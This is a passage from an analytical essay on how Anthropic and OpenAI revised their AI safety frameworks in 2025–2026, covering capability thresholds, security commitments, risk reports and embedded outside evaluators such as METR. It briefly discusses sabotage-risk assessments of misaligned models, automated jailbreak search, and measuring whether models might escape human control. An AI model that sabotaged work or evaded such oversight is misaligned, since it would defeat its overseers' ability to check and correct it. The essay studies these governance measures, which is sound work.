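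The second reason is fairly convincing. The first leaves out what happens after a theft. A single employee who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it fixes a jailbreak. The number of employees who could steal the weights therefore matters less than the number of people who could then use them. Anthropic may still have been right that such a theft was unlikely, and a realistic standard may be better than one that staff can't meet. But this edit changed the standard the company was about to certify itself against, and it fits the suspicious reading better than any other change before 2026.

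### What went in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to withdrawing or deleting a model it couldn't protect. It was also committed to pausing the training of any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to build the next level of security in time without a pause that might last years.

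Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against state-backed thieves is now among the recommendations. In 2025, Anthropic had required it, as a minimum, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. The new policy recommends that developers reach roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, but Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its recommendations unilaterally. The company itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log its AI development activities centrally and use AI to check the logs for problems.

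The recommendations call for protection even against malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, which is far more than the standard Anthropic had set itself nine months before. It seems easy to be strict in recommendations that bind nobody, but Anthropic also seems to have at last written down what it thinks safety needs, without limiting it to what one company can manage.

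Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the one for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, two weeks after publishing its note that ruling out this capability was getting harder. It had less motive to avoid the threshold than the timing suggests, because by its own account it already had most of what crossing it would have required. The revision also introduced a category for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage. A system qualifies if such sabotage is plausible, and Anthropic committed to discussing the risk in its regular reports.

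So the removal saved the company little work. Its main effect was to spare Anthropic a finding that governments and journalists would have noticed. It also left the remaining promises about outside review and delay dependent on the higher threshold alone. Anthropic conceded that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder consequences.

### Thresholds redrawn in 2026

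Anthropic changed its definition of novel biological and chemical weapons work on 26 May 2026. Since February, a model had met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. After the change, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in, from design through to release, for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

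That is a higher bar for the model, since helping an expert team is easier than replacing its scarcest member. But Anthropic lowered the bar for the weapon, which now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. Two weeks later, the company said Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording it had just replaced. The model might still not have met the old definition, because the weapons it could help with might not have been destructive enough. Judging whether the edit mattered would require test results against both definitions.

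The definition of dramatic progress in AI research has changed more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) is the first version to compare progress with an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help.

| Version | What counts as crossing the upper AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Growth in effective computing power over one year equal to two average years of 2018–2024, roughly 1,000-fold |
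| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be at least twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

Anthropic described the April change mainly as a clarification. Readers had asked whether doubling the rate of progress meant doubling what each researcher gets done, and the company said no, since researchers who work twice as fast still have the same number of chips. But the company also replaced a baseline taken from the past with the rate of progress in a world without AI tools, which nobody can observe. That rate is a matter of opinion, and a developer that would prefer not to cross the threshold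 can honestly believe it would have been high, which makes the speed-up from AI look smaller.

The July change tightened the conditions. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 because the easy gains have run out, but AI tools bring the figure back up to 10. That meets the April threshold, because progress is twice what it would have been without the tools, but the July wording would require 20 points a year, twice the earlier rate. By July, Anthropic had also made a smaller change, requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, not just that it "could lead" to it.

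Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. If other obstacles slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. The threshold is a sensible description of one danger, but in the example AI already accounts for half of all progress, and a government might want to know that before overall progress sped up.

These dates are weak evidence about motive. Anthropic released models so often that almost any edit would have come shortly before a launch, and people reread a rule when they are about to apply it. The direction of the edits is more informative. When Anthropic tightened its policy, it mostly added distant thresholds or new procedures, such as the power it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2026 to request an outside review. Edits to provisions that were close to affecting the company mostly loosened them, as with insiders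 in 2025 and the two AI research thresholds in 2026. The lower bar for destructive weapons is an exception. With so few edits, each could have been an honest correction, but honest corrections should go against the company about as often as in its favour.

### The declaration of November 2026

The July wording may not have kept Anthropic below the threshold for long. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold, which would put the crossing within about a week of the last edit.

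Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had filed a prospectus. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, the company acknowledged in an updated filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. It also said it was considering another policy change to keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models.

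On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new filing, which based the determination on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The 2025 definition had covered both observed and projected progress. The February 2026 wording didn't mention projections, but Anthropic restored expected progress to the definition in April.

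Four months after moving the threshold, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it was over the new one. This is the most important evidence against a cynical reading of the edits, because a company that had moved the threshold only to stay below it would be very unlikely to make that announcement. The announcement also weakens the pattern in Anthropic's earlier decisions, when it found reasons not to declare that it had crossed its demanding thresholds.

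But the threshold now required much less of Anthropic. Under the 2025 policy, the same declaration would have required protection against state-backed thieves, and a halt if Anthropic couldn't provide it. Under the July 2026 policy, the strictest duties apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes is itself over the threshold. Anthropic had just said that its newest released model wasn't, so the declaration may have had little immediate effect. The promise to delay also covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop, but only under the conditions about competitors.

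In the terms of the sketch, Anthropic had reduced the consequences of declaring and then declared. Karnofsky predicted this when he argued that milder consequences would make honesty easier. But this is only one case, and the company had other reasons to speak up. METR had published its doubts five days before, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

On 30 November, the company went further. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had already given up its commitment to pause, but defenders of the revision can fairly say that it had kept the option, and that since April it had stated that it might pause in cases its policy didn't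 cover. This doesn't show that the old commitment was unnecessary, because such a commitment is meant for occasions when a company would rather not stop, and this time the chief executive wanted to stop.

### OpenAI's rewriting

OpenAI has changed its framework less often. Its 2023 rule for the most dangerous models allowed development to continue only after safeguards had brought a model's score down. Under the April 2025 rule, a halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is easier. OpenAI made this change about sixteen months before it had a model it couldn't show was below Critical, so it probably wasn't trying to rescue a particular product.

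OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra by its 2025 threshold without first publishing the rewrite it had announced, whereas Anthropic had revised its policy on insiders first. Keeping the old definition made OpenAI's finding easier to believe, but it was also convenient to leave the rest of the policy unchanged, because an updated text might have contained a standard for Critical safeguards that outsiders could have held Astra to. A developer can therefore gain by delaying a rewrite as well as by making one.

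### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The dispute over Anthropic's February revision is partly about the word "commitment". Zvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this made later trust and coordination harder, both between companies and between companies and governments. He credits the company for saying so in advance, but thinks that admitting to a broken promise doesn't undo the harm, even if the promise was a mistake or was never a hard commitment. Some outsiders conclude more broadly that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If the company best known for caution can't keep such a promise, they see little reason to expect the others to.

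Defenders reply that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy. Under the 2025 version, which describes risk governance as "iterative", the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new system as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Williams and Freund add that withdrawing an unrealistic promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it later.

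The documents support both sides. Anthropic called the 2025 policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and in the same document explained how it could change the policy. Such a promise still commits the company to following the policy while it is in force and to telling people when it changes. The commitment to tell people has since weakened slightly. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect, and in July 2026 it promised to do so on or before the day it took effect.

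The right to revise doesn't answer the critics' main complaint. Anyone who read the policy carefully knew that details would change as the science improved, but had less reason to expect Anthropic to drop the central commitment as its models approached the level where keeping it might hurt the company. People who relied on the commitment, for instance when choosing an employer, were relying on it to hold in that situation. The defenders are probably right that openly withdrawing the commitment was the best choice available in February 2026. The critics can accept this and still object to how firmly some people at Anthropic had spoken of it before.

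The criticism also discourages developers from rewriting their policies. In the example at the start of this section, the developer lost 100 in trust by rewriting its policy, and only that loss made it hesitate. If the loss were 300, the developer would lose at least 350 in total by reducing the safeguards, nearly as much as by keeping the promise. If nobody objected, it would lose no trust and could rewrite the policy whenever a threshold came close. A voluntary policy therefore constrains a company only to the extent that people are ready to hold changes against it. Defenders who tell people not to mind a change also weaken the next policy.

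Zvi now treats the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He cites Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-government has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't hold itself to the rules it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead. This test is fair, and outsiders can apply it because Anthropic published its own rules and its recommendations side by side.

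### Laws that make a company follow its own text

Governments have started to turn these voluntary texts into legal duties. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and the EU's AI Act. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must do the same. The designers of if-then frameworks hoped for something like this, but legislators have mostly just required developers to have a framework, and developers still write most of its content, including the thresholds.

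Legally requiring a developer to keep its word stops it from ignoring a policy once it becomes inconvenient, but can also give it a reason to avoid testing. In the sketch, a developer that was prepared to break its promise had no reason to avoid an unwelcome test, because it could look at the result and carry on. If the law compels it to keep the promise, a worrying result can leave it 150 worse off than before, so it has the same reason to avoid the test that an honest developer already had. A law that enforces declarations without checking the quality of the tests may therefore spread the problem to companies that didn't have it.

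The duty also gives developers a reason to word their policies vaguely. Suppose any breach costs a developer 200 in fines and legal trouble. A promise to test every three months, with a 10% chance of being late in a given year, has an expected cost of 20 a year. A promise to test every six months, with a 2% chance of being late, has an expected cost of 4, and a promise to test "regularly" costs almost nothing. Nobody rewards the developer for stricter wording, so a prudent lawyer will recommend "regularly".

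The same lawyer will worry about admitting lapses. Anthropic risked some embarrassment when it volunteered its own in 2024, but under a law that requires a company to follow its framework, similar admissions could be evidence of a violation.

Anthropic has dealt with this by keeping its policy separate from its compliance frameworks for laws such as SB 53. It states that the policy may serve some legal requirements but isn't meant to cover them all. The separation is reasonable because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 defines the term in its own way, so a single document would serve one purpose badly.

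Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has a less flattering explanation. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports his claim, among other charges, that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If that description is right, the gap matters because a model that speeds up AI research can do most of its work while deployed only inside the company. Amodei replied to Calvin at length, listing decisions that required sacrifices and count in the company's favour, including its strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos and its record on SB 53.

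Two documents are not necessarily worse than one. If Anthropic had to put everything into the legally binding text, it might well delete the ambitious promises, and critics could no longer hold it to them. Keeping the well-known policy separate preserves those promises, but SB 53 did not give that policy legal force, so they are no more enforceable than before.

When the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had violated California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that the disputed passage was ambiguous. Such ambiguity was a nuisance for everyone before the law, but it can now serve as a defence, so a company that expects to need one has a reason to leave some passages unclear.

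The effect of ambiguous wording depends largely on who interprets it. Anthropic's 2025 policy let its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer interpret passages that were unintentionally ambiguous. That may be adequate for an internal rule, but it would not work in a law. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have been clearer. If California's authorities read safety frameworks the same way, the risk of an unfavourable reading would give developers a reason to be precise. If they give the company the benefit of the doubt, other developers will learn that they can be vague too.

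The EU Code also requires the risk to be acceptable, so a developer can't comply just by promising little and then doing it. This standard resembles the one Anthropic abandoned in February 2026, when it wrote that it had previously undertaken to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. A European rule may therefore preserve a duty that the company no longer accepts voluntarily. How much of the duty it preserves depends on who decides what is acceptable. If the developer sets the level and the regulator only checks that it kept to it, the developer again has an incentive to promise little.

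Securities law wasn't written for AI, but it may help as well. Anthropic announced its November determination in a filing for investors, and a company that misleads investors about an important risk can face expensive lawsuits. A vaguer safety policy wouldn't remove that liability, though it would leave the company with fewer thresholds to report on. The law also covers only what matters to shareholders, who may care more about a delayed product than about harm to strangers.

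The factories in Gujarat could not redefine pollution, and a strict AI law would put developers in the same position, though developers can still try to influence the law. Calvin also objects to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He says it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Zvi considers the draft stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others. He does not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

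## Design features that reduce the distortions

In the running example, a developer that had promised to declare at a probability of 0.3 ended up 45 worse off for running a free and informative test. This happened because a bad result would bring large losses, the safeguards weren't ready, and a rival would take some of the customers. Developers and their critics have proposed changes to each of these three conditions, and by the end of 2026 they had tried several.

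### Buffers and smaller steps

A safety buffer sets the alarm below the level that worries the developer. Anthropic's sixfold margin, which it dropped in 2024, was one example, and Google DeepMind's alert levels are another. Buffers work well against honest error but, as the running example showed, a lower trigger also gives a developer more reason to avoid a test that might set it off. The developer would mind less if the alarm required only part of the response that the threshold requires. In the running example, the test has a 0.3 chance of raising the developer's belief from 0.2 to 0.5. Suppose a worrying result now requires temporary filters, which cost 60 and halve the chance of harm, instead of a delay costing 400.

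- After a worrying result, the developer expects to lose 60 for the filters and 125 from the remaining risk, or 185 in total.
- Counting the reassuring results too, its expected cost with the test is about 80. Without the test it is still 100, so the developer now wants to run it.
- Society hardly loses by the change. Its expected loss after a worrying result is about 393 with the filters and 400 with the full delay.

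This depends on an effective partial safeguard. If the filters prevented only a tenth of the harm, society's expected loss after a worrying result would be about 660. Steps are therefore easier to design for misuse, where a company can extend its filters one subject at a time, than for theft by a state, where a partial defence may hardly slow the thieves.

Anthropic now plans a step of this kind for biology. Under its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, non-binding safety goals, Anthropic would respond to models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than any past ones by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and drawing up recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. In 2025 it had expected to require ASL-4 for models that could help state weapons programmes. Anthropic has proposed the same approach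 for law. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and altered Roadmap goals, describes a "regulatory ladder" that starts with transparency and basic oversight, adds tougher outside testing and incident reporting, and might end with something like the regulation of nuclear power.

Steps create more boundaries to argue about. A developer can also stay on a low step for a long time by treating each new model as only slightly better than the last. And if one step is much more expensive than the others, developers will be tempted to slant the evidence mainly at that step.

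### When "cannot rule out" is enough

A developer that bears the burden of proof can't avoid a finding simply by not looking. This rule was the basis for the precautionary declarations on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and for OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

The rule becomes hard to sustain once tests can no longer clear any model. Suppose a developer has ten models, one of which is dangerous, and can't rule out the danger in any of them. If each declaration costs 400, declaring all ten costs 4,000, about three times the 1,330 that the one dangerous model would cost society. If each declaration costs 50, declaring all ten costs only 500, well below the cost of that model. The size of the duties therefore has to be matched to the burden of proof. A strict burden with heavy duties gives the company a reason to rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did.

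Precautionary declarations also become less informative when they are frequent. If every new model from a company gets the same rating, and the rating means only that nobody could rule out the danger, a government can't use it to tell an ordinary release from an alarming one. A developer may also start to interpret "rule out" more loosely, and a written policy probably can't prevent that without an outside judge.

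### Assessment without automatic consequences

Anthropic explained in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that each report covers all the company's models together. A system card, by contrast, accompanies a single release. An unfavourable assessment in a Risk Report doesn't automatically stop anything, and Karnofsky expected this to make it easier to write the reports honestly.

A report that never leads to anything is also useless, even if it is honest. Milder consequences weaken the developer's reason to avoid a test, but they reduce the test's value to society in the same proportion. In the running example, if a worrying result always leads to a delay, the test leaves the developer 45 worse off and society 80 better off. If a delay follows only half of worrying reports, because the board insists or a regulator objects only that often, the developer loses about 22 by testing and society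 gains about 40. If no delay ever follows, both figures are zero.

The benefit has to come from tests that a developer would otherwise avoid. Suppose that testing is worth 20 to a company, because of staff conscience or the embarrassment of being seen not to test. If every worrying report led to a delay, a test would cost the company 45, so it would avoid the test and society would gain nothing. If only four in ten worrying reports led to a delay, the test would cost 18, so the company would run it and society would gain 32. On these figures, a report with some consequences is better than either a strict rule or a report with none. How often a delay should follow depends on how much the staff care, which is hard to know from outside.

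Anthropic's second report, published in August 2026, is fairly good evidence of candour. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence because the best task-based tests had saturated.

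A company under a strict if-then rule might have been slower to publish the classifier gap, because the gap could have meant that required safeguards were missing. But the gap also lasted throughout the time Anthropic was writing its first Risk Report, and even candid staff can only report problems they have found.

Decisions that either report changed are harder to find. Anthropic did slow some of its work later in the year, but hacking incidents, outside pressure and its chief executive's worries about speed all seem to have contributed. The reports also come out late. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition covers the position on 15 July, and that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Words like "low" are also not defined numerically, so readers can't tell afterwards whether the company was wrong, a complaint simeon c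 made about the policies in 2023.

### Dated goals

The Roadmap changes Anthropic's goals. It follows Karnofsky's lesson that public targets work best when staff can reach them, and it addresses the loss of urgency that began when Anthropic turned to safeguards nobody could build in time. Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments, and promises to avoid weakening goals simply because it can't meet them.

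| Goal | Due | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, but Anthropic then declined to set the follow-up goal |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Met by the company's Advanced AI Framework |
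| Plan a mock research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly" achieved without the physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the document on how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
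| Automate the search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Marked complete on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Harden security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

Anthropic finished the automated red-teaming nearly three months early, although in February it was only moderately confident of succeeding. It compared its system with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Across eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human search took weeks to months.

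This goal gives staff a stronger incentive to search hard than a capability threshold does, because they meet it by finding flaws. A team testing for a dangerous capability may be looking for a result its employer doesn't want. Other developers could copy this fairly easily, for instance by rewarding an elicitation team for beating the scores that outside testers get from the same model. The weakness is that Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result, though it has promised a fuller account.

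The changes to the other goals are more mixed. Anthropic postponed the mock environment to concentrate on ordinary security, which it thought would help more. That was probably the right choice if, as Karnofsky feared, the company had neglected the many small improvements. By late November the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, though the count doesn't show how serious they were.

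The Constitution goal looks most like a miss. Anthropic kept the document up to date and made its alignment tests routine, but it had not tested its own safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models as extensively as it intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't caught. That reason is sensible if the check was good, but a weak check would also have found nothing new. The change log doesn't mark this or any other goal as missed. Readers have to compare the old wording with the update to see the shortfall, and they can do so only because Anthropic keeps both online.

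In May, Anthropic's staff doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October they had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future". This suggests that a company's view of what is achievable can change within five months. It doesn't refute the earlier doubt, because running finished models in isolation is easier than moving all research onto isolated networks. But if Anthropic had set its goals entirely by what looked achievable in May, it might not have found out what else was possible.

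The larger weakness is that the Roadmap makes safeguards due by a calendar date, whereas an if-then framework makes them due when the capability arrives. Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026. Its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027. Dated goals give staff something to finish, but a company that uses them alone could meet every deadline and still reach a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it are ready.

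### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the reviewer

An outside reviewer could check both the evidence and the developer's interpretation of it. Anthropic tried this as practice before its policy required it. It published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk from misaligned models, together with an internal review and an external one by METR.

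METR has since reviewed several of the company's reports. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version. It reviewed both the published text and a revision from three weeks later, which it expected Anthropic to publish in substantially the same form. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for the February Risk Report, METR had a version with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again issued an updated review to account for changes it expected in the public text. Outside review has therefore coincided with corrections, and readers can compare the two versions of METR's review to see what changed.

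METR has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting some of the reasoning, as it did with the staff survey in the February report. In October 2026, according to Zvi, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report and again affirmed that the risk was low. Bad reasoning is a concern even when the conclusion is true, because the company may use the same argument next year, when the conclusion could be false.

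In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing evaluators permanently inside each frontier company. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Evaluators inside the company address the distortion that is hardest to see from outside. They could learn that a team stopped elicitation after two weeks, or left out a round of fine-tuning, when the published result would look the same either way.

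The promise ran into difficulties within a month. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

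Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- **Narrow investigations:** the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report, has this tier.
- **Wider information:** the evaluator can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can dispute them in public.
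- **Employee-like access:** the evaluator has similar publication rights and works inside the company. METR has this tier.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Independence also depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and, because the arrangement is voluntary, can end it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

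Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of these employees. By comparison, a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

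METR's conduct counts against the harshest version of this criticism, that the reviewer has been captured. It published a damaging analysis of Anthropic's staff survey, and in November it wrote that the company's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had not yet declared. Neither finding directly stopped a product, though, and the arrangement might not survive one that delays the company's most valuable launch. METR's staff must know that they could lose access that hardly anyone else has.

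Of the changes that made auditors more accurate in the Gujarat trial, METR's arrangement clearly shares only one, which is that the client does not pay the evaluator. Random assignment would be hard to copy because few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Repeating part of the work, as the engineers did, is more feasible. A company could let a second evaluator redo a few tests without telling the first which ones.

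Secrecy makes such checks more important. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the heavy redactions in METR's November report make its work harder for others to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping other developers go faster. When the evidence is secret, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and readers have little basis for judging a dispute over a redaction.

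Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. She argues that standards can't develop if everyone relies on opaque judgement. If she is right, two honest evaluators could still reach different verdicts, even though independence removes one source of bias.

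Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to publish a proposal on how governments could support evaluators, including who funds them and how to protect their independence. Until someone other than the company controls evaluators' funding and the protections for their independence, embedded evaluators are better at exposing poor practice than at stopping it.

Employees can also expose poor practice if they can do so safely. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic already gives all its full-time employees the unredacted Roadmap, so many employees could notice if it quietly abandoned a redacted part of a goal.

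Such channels work best against concealment, since hiding a test result is easy to recognise as wrong. They help less when someone interprets a doubtful result generously, which may look like ordinary disagreement to colleagues. They might even make records worse, because people who expect an outsider to read their messages may leave out their doubts, as staff at the German banks may have done with bad opinions of borrowers.

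### Judging before launch day

A company is under most pressure just before a launch, when it has a finished model and customers waiting. If delay costs 400 at that point but only 100 at the start of training, reviewing early lowers the private trigger in the running example from 0.80 to 0.20. The company therefore resists an early review less, but reviewers have less evidence because there is no trained model to test.

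OpenAI reviews models at each stage from training to release. The August restrictions on Astra show why this can help, since they applied to internal work about four weeks before the model reached customers. But when there are many reviews, each approval makes the next refusal harder, and a reviewer with doubts can leave them for the next stage.

Companies can most easily skip safety checks when they deploy a model internally. Under Anthropic's retired Constitution goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow a temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit was complete, and Anthropic expected that he "usually will". The company promised to finish the audit within a reasonable time and examine such decisions in its Risk Reports. But a model that helps with AI research could do a lot of work before the audit was finished.

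OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case requires a company to set out its reasoning, so critics can challenge a particular step. But the company still writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and a persuasive author can hide a weak step in a long document. Cotra's doubts also apply here, since reviewers need an agreed way to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

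In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from that month to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. Small-scale research continued, so the company didn't give up all progress for those weeks.

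The company also began testing a 14-day wait. When a new model advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making the next generation more capable until 14 days after training ends. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security work if they have confirmed it is safe to use internally.

Because the 14-day wait applies whatever the tests find, a developer loses nothing extra by discovering something bad on day three, at least until it has to decide what to do about it. The rule therefore gives staff time to test without giving them a reason to test badly. A company could still exploit the definitions by arguing about when training ended, or by dividing a large advance into several small ones that each fall short of advancing the frontier. The wait in Anthropic's trial is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

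### Removing the rival's advantage

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's February policy commits the company to matching competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and it can implement them at similar cost. This works in the opposite direction from an escape clause. In the earlier example, where one developer's safeguards stopped 95 attacks in 100 and a rival's stopped 50, such a commitment by the rival should raise its figure towards 95. A company that invents a good safeguard would then have less reason to fear that it alone will pay for it.

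The promise depends heavily on the words "similar cost", and Anthropic judges the cost of its own work. It also has to know what its rivals do, which it has admitted is often difficult. The promise spreads improvements but does little to produce new ones, because if every company promised only to match the others, each might wait for another to invent an expensive safeguard.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can produce them as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract talent and customers, and rivals copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says the companies almost always become more interested in those practices. In the sketch this lowers D, since caution wins some business back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,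 likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the technology by staying in front, and thinks Anthropic's version of "the top" is still far too low.

A legal rule that bound all developers would do more, because rivals couldn't ignore it. Suppose half of the 400 that a developer loses through delay is business lost to rivals. If the law made those rivals wait in the same circumstances, the developer's loss from delay would fall to 200 and its private trigger from 0.80 to 0.40. The test in the running example would then lower the developer's expected cost from 100 to 85, instead of raising it to 145. The developer would still prefer a looser trigger than the 0.30 it promised, but it would no longer have a reason to avoid the test.

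Anthropic has asked for such rules for some time. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News gives in most detail:

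- **Risk assessment:** developers assess a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
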